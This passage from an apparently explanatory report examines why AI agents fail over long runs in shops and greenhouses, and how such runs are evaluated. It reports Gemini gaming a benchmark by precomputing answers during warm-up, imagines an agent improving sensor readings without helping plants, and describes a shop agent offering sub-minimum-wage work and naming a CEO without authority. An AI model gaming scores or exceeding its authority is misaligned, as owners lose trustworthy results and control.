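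People remained essential in the office too. They delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and approved each purchase, since the agent could not pay. They also corrected its judgement. Both agents were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After reports of theft, the agent tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. After a disputed vote on the CEO's name, it announced that a member of staff had become the actual CEO, and the organisers had to reverse the decision.

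Petersson was much more positive in June 2026. He told Fortune (2026) that the office machine had done so well that it became boring, and that he doubted humans could do much better. He gave no figures to support this, and his company built the system. A fair test would give a human shopkeeper the same fridge, customers and budget for several months, and count the hours people spend helping the agent.

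### Simulation and shop compared

Several of the failures in the real shops could not have happened in the original simulator:

| Failure | Vending-Bench (2025) | Real shops |
|---|---|---|
| Acting as if goods had arrived too early | Common start of a collapse | Not reported |
| Increasingly extreme messages during a delay | Yes | Yes |
| Abandoning the business | Yes | Not reported |
| Giving in to customers who ask for discounts | Impossible, as customers are a formula | Yes |
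| Believing an impostor | Impossible for the same reason | Yes |

Simulated customers in Vending-Bench respond to prices, but they never ask for a discount, claim to be someone else or suggest an illegal contract. A model could therefore do well in the benchmark and still lose money to customers who haggle. Vending-Bench 2 addresses part of this problem by including refund demands.

The two settings share one important failure: an agent treated an ordinary delay as a disaster, as with the missing delivery. When Andon Labs staff were slow to handle some refunds, a CEO agent wrote page after page about a nuclear payment apocalypse, though only about 30 minutes had passed. This failure is also the most relevant to a greenhouse, where nobody haggles but every action takes time to have an effect.

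No agent in the real shops collapsed completely, but this doesn't show that real conditions prevent a collapse. Most of the agents there used newer models. People also noticed their mistakes, answered their questions and reminded them to make a profit, whereas agents in the simulator were only instructed to continue. Andon Labs found that such reminders helped to keep its agents on track.

The real customers were not typical either, since many worked at AI companies. Andon Labs reports that customers tried to trick each agent several times on most days. In an ordinary office, the agents would probably have lost less money to discounts and free goods, but fewer people might have been able to recognise when an agent was going wrong.

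## Why memory and planning fail over long runs

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's vending business collapsed after the agent wrongly assumed a delivery had arrived and based its later decisions on that mistake. Other long runs fail in similar ways. An agent may lose a fact it needs or rely on an outdated one, which is a memory failure. Planning can fail even when the agent has the right facts, if it acts too late, too often or without checking the result.

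### Why an agent can't keep everything

Claude checked Sol, the tomato plant, every 15 to 30 minutes, or 4,800 to 9,600 times in 100 days. If each check adds 1,500 tokens of readings, reasoning and actions, the full record would be 7.2 to 14.4 million tokens. Some current models have a context window of one million tokens, which the record would have filled in one to two weeks.

A larger window would solve only part of the problem. The harness would have to send the whole record again at every check, so the amount of text sent would grow with the square of the number of checks:

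total tokens ≈ tokens per check × (number of checks)² ÷ 2

For Sol, this gives 17 to 69 billion tokens. The wheat agent that Kaushik and colleagues tested needed only about 24 million tokens for a whole season, because its calls were short.

A harness therefore has to drop or shorten older text. Many use context compaction, in which the model replaces the original messages with a summary of the run so far. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that this did little harm on realistic long tasks. The performance of two models with million-token windows changed little as the compaction threshold varied between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At those thresholds, however, Sol's record would have needed about 19 to 90 compactions. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), OpenAI's coding tool Codex warns users that several compactions can make the model less accurate.

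### How each kind of memory fails

Suppose a worker replaces a greenhouse pump on day 12, and the new pump delivers half as much water per minute. On day 60, the agent has to decide how long to run it.

If the harness keeps only recent turns, the agent may forget about the replacement. How soon this happens depends on the pace of the run. The six turns in *SlowLab* cover about two months, but at Sol's pace they would cover three hours at most.

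A notebook preserves the fact if the agent wrote it down on day 12, but the agent may not have thought it important, or may have deleted it later to make room. Outdated entries can also cause mistakes. If the notebook still lists the first pump's flow rate, the agent will run the new pump for the usual time and the plants will get half the water they need.

A fact must survive many successive summaries to last through a long run. The compaction prompt in *RECAP* (2026) specifies a handoff to another agent, covering progress, decisions, constraints, next steps and important data. The new context contains the original task, this summary and the latest action with its result. The harness deletes the previous summary, so anything missing from the new one is lost. If a fact has a 98% chance of surviving each compaction, independently of the others, it has a 40% chance of surviving 45 of them and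 a 16% chance of surviving 90.

Summaries also copy errors. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that an agent can't detect an error from the summary alone, because the summary doesn't show where its conclusions came from. For example, "The pump works normally" could be based on a flow meter reading or a guess.

Summaries also lose more detail as histories get longer. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026), four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters wrote summaries of about the same length however much text they had to summarise. Standing instructions are especially easy to lose. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested whether summaries preserved users' constraints on a task, and at most 28.6% of those taken from real coding work survived. A greenhouse agent could lose an instruction such as "never heat while the vents are open" and have no sign that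 anything was missing.

Summaries can add unsupported claims. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examined 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that most include instructions to record decisions and next steps. Much of the reasoning in the resulting summaries had no basis in what the environment had reported, and the model regenerated it at every compaction. Most failed runs followed a specific entry in a summary.

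Sol's harness summarised each cycle separately. As DeVido (@d33v33d0) describes it, Claude ended each cycle by calling a "sleep" tool, where it recorded its observations and actions and chose how long to wait. The harness then deleted the rest of the cycle. This prevents an error from passing through a long chain of summaries, but the summaries accumulate. At 100 tokens each, 9,600 summaries would fill 960,000 tokens of a million-token window. A year-long run would also need to shorten or remove old summaries.

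A searchable store can keep everything, including the notes on both pumps, but choosing between them is difficult. *PACMI* (2026) notes that a stale memory can remain highly relevant to a query, so a search for the pump's flow may still return the old value. The later note may not mention the flow. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an implicit conflict, where a new observation makes an older memory invalid without directly contradicting it. The models it tested often accepted outdated assumptions in a question and had difficulty recognising that one change made related memories invalid. The tests concerned facts about users, but a change of pump creates the same problem.

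Agents don't always use the correct fact when they have it. In the hardest tests in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the memory system supplied the correct, latest value in 55 episodes, but the agent acted on it in only 30. Better retrieval hardly changed this. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes a related failure in which an agent acts on a stale memory even though the current context already contains the right answer. Frequent updates worsen the problem because stored facts can interfere with one another, according to research cited in *FlowState* (2026).

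Structured state avoids many of these problems by storing one current value for each item. A program could measure the new pump's flow and overwrite the old number. *PACMI* also tracks which records depend on others, so replacing the pump could invalidate the watering times calculated from its old flow. But a structured record contains only what its designer thought to include. A record of Biosphere 2's air would probably have had no field for carbon dioxide absorbed by concrete. The program that fills the fields can also be wrong, like the database query that gave the Raspberry Pi agent four hours of data labelled as one hour.

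### Errors in planning

An agent with a perfect memory could still stick to a bad plan. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) explains that long tasks encourage agents to adopt assumptions early and reuse them over many steps, which makes the agents less likely to question those assumptions later. An agent's plans can stay consistent with each other while drifting further from reality. This happened when the vending agent decided that its business was dead and stopped looking for the delivery.

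Agents may also wait when acting early would be better. In the *SlowLab* campaign where DeepSeek left two compartments empty, Ding and Feng recorded its explanation on day 150 that it was waiting for the first crops to finish so that it could see their totals. Each empty compartment could have grown a full crop in the meantime.

The opposite mistake is to react to every change in a noisy measurement. Suppose the soil contains 33% water, the agent waters below 30%, and the sensor's random error has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. About 6.7% of readings will fall below 30% by chance, which is about six false alarms a day at one reading every 15 minutes. If the agent averages the four readings from each hour, the standard deviation falls to 1 point and a false alarm occurs about once a month. This assumes the errors are independent. Averaging would not help with a sensor that always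 reads too low.

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that language model agents can make different decisions from run to run even when demand and the state of the supply chain are identical.

Many agents also fail to check whether an action worked. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software-engineering agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases. They still solved 72% of their tasks, because a failed test or an error message revealed the problem. Agents that operated a computer through its screen usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19%, because they got less useful feedback on whether a correction had worked.

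A greenhouse may give even less feedback. A command to open a valve can succeed in software even when the pipe is blocked. An agent that then reports "watered" has confirmed only that it sent the command. It needs a flow meter or a later soil reading to check whether the water arrived.

Agents often leave such checks too late. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to sort agents' steps into six activities, including planning, acting and verifying. The agents spent the least effort on verification and left it to the end. Runs with more verification succeeded more often, but about a quarter of those with the most still failed. It is unclear how much of the link is causal, because an agent whose run is going well may have more time for checks.

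### Watering again too soon

Delays are a particular problem in physical processes. For example, a pot's soil sensor reads 28%, and the agent's target is at least 30%. The agent checks every 30 minutes and adds enough water each time to raise the moisture by 4 percentage points, but the water takes 90 minutes to reach the sensor. This example assumes the plant uses no water in the meantime.

| Time | Sensor reading | Water not yet at the sensor | Agent's action |
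|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | 28% | 0 points | Waters |
| 9:30 | 28% | 4 points | Waters again |
| 10:00 | 28% | 8 points | Waters again |
| 10:30 | 32% | 8 points | Stops |
| 11:00 | 36% | 4 points | None |
| 11:30 | 40% | 0 points | None |

One dose of water would have been enough, but the agent gave three. Checking more often would make the mistake worse. With a check every 15 minutes, the agent would water six times before the sensor registered the first dose, and the moisture would reach 52%.

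The agent can avoid this by adding the water that is still on its way:

expected moisture = sensor reading + effect of water not yet at the sensor

At 9:30, this gives 28% + 4 points = 32%, so the agent waits. It can only calculate this if it remembers the first dose and knows roughly how long the delay is. If the sensor still hasn't detected the water well past 90 minutes, the agent should suspect a blocked pipe rather than keep waiting.

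Researchers have long studied the same mistake in the Beer Game, a simulated supply chain with a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Players decide each week how much to order. Many forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received, so they order too much and later too little. Language-model agents also swung between these extremes in *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025), even though they told each other how much they were ordering and why. When they also shared how their orders would change under different conditions, the total cost fell 41.8%, from $7,300 to $4,251. The supply chain also recovered from demand shocks in three or four rounds instead of more than ten.

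*Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) isolates the role of memory using much simpler simulated agents without language models. Agents that responded only to the current, delayed signal were the least stable. Agents that learned from past results were more stable, and those with a fixed policy were unaffected by the delay. The simulation modeled punishment by institutions, so it is only an analogy for irrigation, but it suggests why a fixed watering schedule can beat an agent that responds to every reading.

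### UltraHorizon

To study long exploration more directly, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraHorizon*, gave five language models three tasks in which they had to discover hidden rules:

- In Mystery Grid, the agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid and works out how five letters affect its score and energy. One letter, for example, has a different effect when the agent's energy is low.
- In Sequence Exploration, it enters pairs of letter sequences and works out five rules that transform them.
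- In Alien Genetics Laboratory, it crosses imaginary organisms with three copies of each gene and works out how they inherit their size, colour and shell.

The agents had a notebook and could run Python code. In the standard version, they had to complete 50 interactions with the environment in each of the first two tasks and 25 in the third. Another language model then marked their explanations out of 100. The 33 human participants averaged 26.52, while the best model averaged 14.33. The paper doesn't explain why the human average differs from 32.56, the simple average of the human scores on the three tasks (25.88, 24.29 and 47.50), but humans were ahead on either figure. The models date from 2025, so the size of the gap may be out of date.

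To explain these failures, Luo and colleagues emphasise in-context locking, where an agent sticks to an early assumption or habit and stops exploring alternatives. In the genetics task, DeepSeek-V3 kept crossing blue and white organisms for dozens of steps and wrote almost the same note each time. Forgetting can't explain most of the failures. The standard runs averaged between 23,000 and 79,000 tokens, well below the 128,000-token limit, so most earlier messages should still have been available.

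Luo and colleagues also measured how uncertain GLM-4.5 was about each next token. This uncertainty fell during the runs and rose slightly at the end, which they interpret as evidence of locking. This is weak evidence on its own, because a model would also become more certain if it were learning the rules or writing in a repetitive format.

They attribute the failures either to locking or to gaps in the model's basic abilities, and describe eight patterns (the paper's introduction says nine, but its classification lists eight):

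| Pattern | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Repetitive looping | Repeats steps that achieve nothing |
| Premature convergence | Settles on an explanation too early |
| Incoherent planning | Makes plans that contradict each other or omit necessary steps |
| Misaligned tool usage | Chooses the wrong tool or misreads its output |
| Memory issues | Forgets or overwrites important facts |
| Uncontrolled experiments | Changes several things at once |
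| Error propagation | Repeats a mistake after negative feedback |
| Environment mis-modelling | Keeps a wrong or outdated idea of how the environment works |

Several of these mistakes would have serious consequences in a greenhouse. For example, an agent that changes the temperature, lighting and carbon dioxide together can't tell which change helped the crop, and it may have to wait months to try again.

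Luo and colleagues conclude that task length is a major bottleneck. Their main evidence is that GLM-4.5's score in Mystery Grid fell from 34.4% with one hidden rule to 5.62% with five. But these scores are percentages of the rules available, which works out to an average of 0.34 rules found when there was one and 0.28 when there were two to five. The agent may have found it harder to keep track of more rules, or perhaps only one kind of rule was easy enough to find. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

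Giving the agents more steps brought little benefit. GLM-4.5's score in Mystery Grid peaked at 7.30 with 125 steps and fell to 6.56 with 150, and its best result in the genetics task came with only 25 steps. Some agents stopped much earlier when they could choose when to finish. DeepSeek-V3's tool calls in the genetics task fell from about 71 to 12, yet its score rose slightly, so the extra experiments had apparently helped it little.

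### Learning from earlier attempts

*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents benefit from their own experience. Seven models worked on 36 tasks in AI research and engineering, such as making a program run faster. Each run had a time limit of 2 to 12 hours and received a score from 0 to 1. The main comparison covered 756 runs, and the study cost about $100,000.

Li and colleagues first tested the effect of experience within a task. They stopped runs near the middle and continued each in two ways. One agent kept its experience, while the other started from the same solution without the earlier conversation, notes or code comments. They compared the next version each agent produced. Experience raised the average score for six of the seven models, by up to 0.145, and lowered it by 0.013 for Kimi K2.7 Code.

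Of the six models that gained from retained experience, Claude Opus 4.7 gained the least, at 0.036. This may be because Opus could find a good next step without that experience. Retained experience usually helped agents avoid dead ends and reuse settings that had worked. Less often, it preserved a wrong conclusion or kept the agent close to a mediocre solution.

In the second test, agents wrote down lessons from one task and used them in others. The average effect ranged from a loss of 0.017 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to a gain of 0.093 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's lessons emphasised checking constraints, verifying results and going back to an earlier version after a failure. The number of its runs that scored zero fell from 13 of 57 to none.

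Lessons could also mislead the agents. Opus spent six rounds applying a caching trick from an earlier task to inputs that rarely repeated, which only slowed the program down. Gemini learned to exploit the scoring by calculating an answer during the warm-up and returning it during the timed test. Its best score on that task rose by 0.620, although the calculation was no faster. A greenhouse agent could similarly learn to improve sensor readings without helping the plants, for example by watering only the soil around the probe.

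The gains between tasks may be somewhat overstated. Li and colleagues used the same earlier runs to select 19 tasks on which the models had room to improve and to set the baseline. Some of those runs would have scored badly by chance, so new attempts would have done better on average even without lessons. Chance is unlikely to explain all of DeepSeek's improvement, but a fresh set of runs without lessons would have been a better baseline.

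### What stronger models have improved

Complete collapse seems to be rarer in the second version of Vending-Bench than in the first, although the two are not directly comparable. Newer models are also good at carrying out individual changes. The seven models Li and colleagues tested scored between 0.880 and 0.967 out of 1 for producing versions that run and work correctly. They differed more in how well they responded to feedback, scoring between 0.772 and 0.928. Opus 4.7, the best model overall, kept 98% of the highest score it had reached during a run, compared with 80% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Stronger models were also more consistent. The gap between the best and worst model was 0.237 when Li and colleagues averaged three attempts and 0.122 when they counted each model's best attempt.

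Studies from 2026 still report stale memories, lost constraints and late checks, and there is less evidence of progress on these failures. Few researchers have run old and new models on the same long task with the same harness, so it is hard to measure how much any of them has declined.

### Remedies

Some remedies protect the agent's memory. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, a separate program extracted the user's constraints and stored them outside the summary. More than 90% of the constraints survived in the controlled tests, and agents complied with them in 93.4% to 96.3% of cases. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* removed summary entries that the environment's output did not support. This made results more reliable for both models tested, on both sets of office and app tasks, without using more tokens.

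Luo and colleagues tried resetting agents when their context was nearly full. The harness deleted everything except the basic instructions, and the agent then reread its notebook. Their chart shows better scores for GLM-4.5 with resets, but they don't give the numbers. A reset can free an agent from a long record of repeated mistakes only if the agent hasn't copied those mistakes into its notes.

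Other remedies check decisions before they take effect. In Liu and colleagues' tests of Mímir, the soil simulation, the limits on the final action and the revision of proposals each reduced the control cost by 40% to 80%. In the watering example, a rule that locks the pump for 90 minutes after each dose would prevent the mistake with almost no extra effort, though it would need exceptions for emergencies such as heatwaves.

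A harness can also interrupt an agent that sticks to its plan for too long. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 improve the harness of another model, LongCat 2.0, over four rounds. The new harness included instructions to save each verified improvement and to restore the best version before finishing. After every five saved versions, it prompted the agent to check whether progress had stalled and whether a larger change was needed. In one task, the agent then switched to another programming language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

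The average score rose by 0.12 on the three tasks used to develop the harness, and by 0.06 on other tasks of the same kind. GPT-5.5 gained 0.03 with the same harness. Scores did not clearly improve on unrelated kinds of task, so rules that help an agent grow tomatoes may need to be tested again before it uses them to run a shop or a water system.

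## How long runs are measured

A stronger model or a new harness rule may seem to help an agent through a season when the agent only had better weather. To tell the difference, evaluators have to run the agent many times under conditions it has not seen and run simpler methods under the same conditions. They also have to cause some faults on purpose and record every time a person helps. None of the main cases does all of this:

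| Case | Setting | Length | Decisions | Runs | Baselines | Human help | Hidden from the agent | Injected faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherry tomatoes, Hemming and colleagues | Real | 161 days | Set-points every five minutes | One per team | Growers | Crop experts, staff | Crop response, weather | None |
| Dwarf tomatoes, Maree and colleagues | Real | 70–80 days | Climate, irrigation, spacing, harvest date | One per algorithm | Organisers' algorithm | Staff, overrides by two teams | Crop response, weather | None |
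| *SlowLab*, Ding and Feng | Simulated | 365 days | 30–42 model calls | 96 per model | Grower's setting, tuned optimiser | None | Plant variety, building, test weather | None |
| Wheat, Kaushik and colleagues | Simulated | 241 days | One action a day | One result per site | Untreated field, fixed schedule, RL | None | Most crop and soil variables | None |
| Irrigation, Liu and colleagues | Past records and a soil model | Whole seasons | One a day | About 19 crop-years | Past schedule, two rules, RL | None | Later weather | None |
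| Sol, DeVido | Real | 100 days | 4,800–9,600 checks | One plant | None | Unclear who restarted the system | Crop response | None, one accidental crash |
| Water recycling, Bonasso and colleagues | Real | 282 days | Continuous | One | None | Checks every six hours, restarts | Wear, bacteria | None, many accidental |
| Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs | Simulated | 365 days | As many as the agent chooses | Five per model | Estimate of a good strategy | None | Customer demand | Late and failed deliveries |
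| Office shop, Anthropic and Andon Labs | Real | Months | As many as the agent chooses | One shop | None | Stocking, approval of purchases | Customer demand | None |

The real runs have the most realistic conditions but the fewest repetitions. Only Vending-Bench 2 has disruptions built in.

Ding and Feng similarly compared eight benchmarks and simulators on criteria such as delayed outcomes, irreversible actions and preregistration. *SlowLab* is the only one that fully meets all eight criteria, but its designers chose the criteria and did not include injected faults, which *SlowLab* lacks.

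Hidden conditions matter because a language model's training data may include good advice on growing tomatoes. If the same settings were best at every site, an agent could score well by recalling them, without learning anything from its own crops.

A longer run isn't always harder. *AgriManager* (2026), which connects language models and RL controllers to several crop simulators, includes a 19-year rotation of maize and soybeans. The agent chooses a crop once a year, so the run contains about 19 crop choices, though each affects later crops by changing the carbon and nitrogen in the soil.

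### Outcomes and procedure

Yield, profit and survival are outcome scores. They measure what the owner of a greenhouse cares about, but they also depend on luck:

outcome = effect of the agent's decisions + effect of the conditions + chance

Evaluators can remove much of the effect of conditions by comparing two agents site by site, on the same sites and in the same weather. Averaging over several seasons reduces the effect of chance. On the development sites for *SlowLab*, the difference between two policies at one site had a standard error of €0.76 per square metre after averaging over three weather years. Ding and Feng had decided in advance to treat differences below €2 as negligible.

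The choice of outcome can also change which system ranks first. *AgriManager* offers four goals with one of its simulators: high yield, high profit, careful use of water and careful use of nutrients. Kaushik and colleagues define the wheat agent's goal as yield minus the cost of resources, but they never calculate this score, which might have put the agent ahead of the RL controller in South Dakota.

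Process scores measure how an agent works, such as how many faults it finds, how quickly it repairs them and how often it breaks a rule. They provide many observations per run, whereas a harvest provides only one. But a good process score doesn't guarantee a good harvest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a related problem in digital work, where agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by automatic tests. An evaluation of a long run therefore needs to score both the process and the outcome.

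Injected faults make process scores much cheaper to measure. Suppose that an agent repairs about half of its faults within a day, and an evaluator wants to know this rate to within 10 percentage points. That takes about 96 faults:

faults needed = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 96

If faults start by chance on 5% of days, a 60-day run has three on average, and the evaluator needs 32 runs. Injecting a fault every three days on average reduces this to five runs. The injected faults should resemble those in real equipment, such as a slowly drifting sensor, and shouldn't follow a schedule that the agent can learn. If they come too often, they may also interact in ways that rarely happen in practice.

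### Choosing the baselines

A good evaluation includes four baselines, because each rules out a different explanation for a high score:

| Baseline | What it means if the agent does better |
|---|---|
| Doing nothing | The agent does more good than harm |
| Fixed schedule | Responding to measurements probably helps |
| Tuned conventional controller | The language model adds something that simpler software does not |
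| Expert with the same equipment | The agent may make better decisions than the person it would replace |

Doing nothing is the simplest baseline, and it can show that a test is too easy. Habdank's habitat, for example, stays livable without an operator. A fixed-schedule baseline should supply a sensible total amount of water and fertiliser, which the one in the wheat study did not.

The conventional controller needs as much care as the agent. Ding and Feng tried three sizes for the area in which their optimiser starts its search. The largest did best on the development sites, and an even larger one might have done better, so their optimiser is a strong baseline but not an upper limit.

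Experts can be a weak baseline when they don't know the project. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, but they probably take longer than someone who works on the same project every day. Similarly, a good grower may need a season to learn how an unfamiliar greenhouse behaves.

With both a simple baseline and an estimate of the best possible result, an evaluator can put scores on a common scale:

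share of possible gain = (agent − simple baseline) ÷ (best known result − simple baseline)

On the eight *SlowLab* sites where Ding and Feng searched for the best policy, the optimiser achieved 64% of the possible gain over the grower's setting. GLM scored −9%, DeepSeek −40% and MiMo −68%. A negative percentage means the grower would have done better to ignore the agent's recommendation. These percentages are approximate because the best known result is uncertain.

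### How many runs are enough

Eight sites are too few to rank the three models. *SlowLab* provides three comparisons on different numbers of sites, and each gives a different order:

| Sites | Best model | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | GLM | DeepSeek | MiMo |
| 16 | MiMo | GLM | DeepSeek |
| 48 | GLM | MiMo | DeepSeek |

A standard formula estimates how many runs an evaluator needs to tell two agents apart:

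runs per agent ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The standard deviation measures how much one agent's results vary between runs, and the difference is the smallest gap between the agents' true averages that the evaluator wants to detect. With this many runs, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance level. The formula assumes that both agents' results vary equally and don't contain extreme values.

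In *EcoGym*'s simulated shop, Gemini 3 Flash's results had a standard deviation of $4,127. To detect a $2,000 difference between it and a similarly variable agent, an evaluator would need 16 × (4,127 ÷ 2,000)², or about 68, runs of each agent. With five runs each, the evaluator could detect only a difference of at least $7,300, which is more than Gemini 3 Flash's average net worth.

| Test | Standard deviation | Difference to detect | Runs per agent |
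|---|---|---|---|
| Shop in *EcoGym* | $4,127 | $2,000 | 68 |
| Shop in *EcoGym* | $4,127 | $4,000 | 17 |
| Seasons of barley in WOFOSTGym | 805 kg/ha | 440 kg/ha | 54 |
| Repeated campaigns on one *SlowLab* site | €5/m² | €2/m² | 100 |

The €5 in the last row is typical of the language models, whose standard deviations in the pilot ranged from €4.20 to €6.30. Ding and Feng's first, untuned optimiser had a standard deviation of €11.84 and would have needed about 560 runs.

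Published results don't always allow this calculation. On the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra averaged $4,333 more than Claude Opus 5, with five runs each. If the ± values beside the averages are standard deviations, the lead is about four times its standard error and is unlikely to be due to chance. If they are standard errors, the lead is only 1.8 times its standard error, and chance could explain it.

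Testing both agents under the same conditions reduces the number of runs because they share good and bad sites. The formula then becomes:

sites needed ≈ 8 × (standard deviation of the differences ÷ difference)²

If the differences between two agents vary by €5 from site to site, 50 sites are enough to detect an average difference of €2. Ding and Feng used 48, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting differences of €1.30 to €3.03, depending on the comparison. Before comparing methods, they averaged the two campaigns each model ran on a site. Treating the campaigns as separate sites would have made the results look more certain than they were, because both share the same building and plant variety.

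Measuring survival requires even more runs because each run gives only a yes or a no. An evaluator needs about 200 runs of each agent to distinguish one that keeps 90% of its crops alive from one that keeps 80% alive. Completing these runs in six real greenhouse compartments, with two crops a year, would take more than 30 years. Real trials should therefore measure something more detailed than survival, such as profit or the time needed to repair each fault. Evaluators can also use simulation first to eliminate the weaker agents.

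### Checking a simulator

Researchers usually check a simulator by replaying a real season, as Katzin and colleagues did with GreenLight. They need records that weren't used to tune the simulator, because they can adjust a model until it matches almost any season they already have. They should also decide how much error is acceptable before the test, as Ding and Feng did with their simulator, which failed on temperature and humidity.

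A replay tests the simulator only under settings that people have used. An agent may try combinations that no grower would choose, for which nobody has checked the simulator's predictions. It may even find settings that are profitable only because of an error in the simulator. The best check for comparing agents would be to grow real crops under two policies that the simulator ranks clearly and see whether the harvests rank the same way. A simulator could pass this check even if its exact temperature predictions were wrong.

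Ding and Feng replayed 12 campaigns on another computer and got identical results. This rules out hidden randomness in the software, but it does not show that the simulator is realistic, because an unrealistic simulator would also repeat its errors.

Some conclusions remain valid when a simulator fails its check. For example, an agent that breaks the required reply format a dozen times a year has a problem even if the simulated air temperature is wrong. A ranking of agents is still useful if it holds when researchers vary the assumptions they are unsure about. Exact amounts, such as profits or litres of water saved, are much less reliable, as are claims that particular settings are safe for a crop.

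Several simulators provide a better test than one. *AgriManager* includes three established crop models, so researchers can check whether an agent that does well in one also does well in the others. Even if the agent does well in all three, the models may leave out the same problems.

Failure in a simplified greenhouse simulator is often stronger evidence than success. An agent that can't run a greenhouse without pests or broken pumps is unlikely to do better when they are added, but success without them doesn't show that an agent could handle them. Failure is weaker evidence when the simulator is harder than reality, as *SlowLab* is because its set-points are fixed.

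### Counting human help

Two agents may produce the same harvest even though people had to rescue one of them every week. A simple measure would show the difference:

intervention rate = corrections, rescues and restarts ÷ weeks of operation

Evaluators should record approvals separately from the hours of routine manual work. A person who approves every purchase may never change one, but still has the chance to stop every mistake.

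In the dwarf tomato trial, the six algorithms ran for a total of about 65 weeks, and the teams overrode them three times, or about once every 22 weeks, not counting repairs and pest control by the staff. NASA's water system halted roughly 25 times. If all those halts fell within the main 40 weeks of the test, staff had to restart it about every 11 days.

A short run without interventions is weak evidence of a low intervention rate. Even if nobody had intervened in Sol's run of a little over 14 weeks, the true rate could be as high as one intervention every five weeks, because at that rate about 5% of runs that long would have none. Evaluators should also record whether the run would have ended without each intervention, since restarting a crashed controller may matter more than ten small changes to the temperature.

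Two drives by NASA's Perseverance rover show that a useful system that needs approval can be quite different from an autonomous one. The rover drove 210 metres on Mars on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres two days later, along routes planned with Claude. Buntz (2026) reports in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars* that engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Claude Code to analyse images and slope data from orbit. The model identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples and wrote waypoints in the rover's command language.

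Before the rover moved, the engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, and reviewed ground-level images. According to Anthropic, they made only minor changes. For example, they refined the route through one narrow corridor because the sand ripples there were clearer from the ground than from orbit.

This operation was supervised because people could change or reject any part of the plan. A signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer the rover in real time, and people had to make any changes in advance. The drives show that a language model can draft a usable route, and the engineers estimated that drafting routes this way would halve their planning time. The drives did not test what would have happened if the rover had followed the original draft.

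A greenhouse could use the same arrangement for a few irreversible decisions, such as ending a crop. It would not work for set-points that change every five minutes, because someone would have to approve 288 of them a day.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, which is expressed in skilled-human working time, is the best-known measure of how long a task an AI agent can do, and its name makes it easy to misread. METR runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

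chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had already noted in January that its suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. In a March analysis, METR (2026) said the suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the uncertainty in a horizon was often a factor of two in either direction.

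METR later extended its tests in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more tasks that require judgement. The models were weaker at judgement than at coding. They designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of these useful.

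Independent analyses suggest treating any single time horizon estimate with caution. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47% but changes their doubling time by less than 10%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

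METR says its time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not the length of time that agents can act autonomously. Even an exact horizon would therefore not predict how many weeks an agent can run a greenhouse. A thermostat, for example, can hold a temperature for years without being able to do any of METR's software tasks.

Skilled-human hours are also hard to convert into weeks of operation. Suppose a grower spends 20 minutes a day on decisions for a 161-day tomato crop. That adds up to about 54 hours, longer than any task in the suite that METR described in March. But METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that reasoning, the tomato crop is a 20-minute task repeated 161 times if the agent can make each day's decisions from that day's readings, but closer to a single long task if it has to remember an experiment from January.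 Most greenhouse work probably falls in between.

A 50% chance of success is also far too low for a decision that an agent makes every day. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success as 4 hours. If its 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, then b equals 1 in METR's formula, and the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 10 minutes. However, METR's March analysis found that other reasonable curves could lower the 50% horizon of recent models by up to 35% and double the 80% horizon. If both changes were that large, the 99% horizon would be more than 4 hours. The current data can't show which estimate is closer to the truth, and METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks to measure one.

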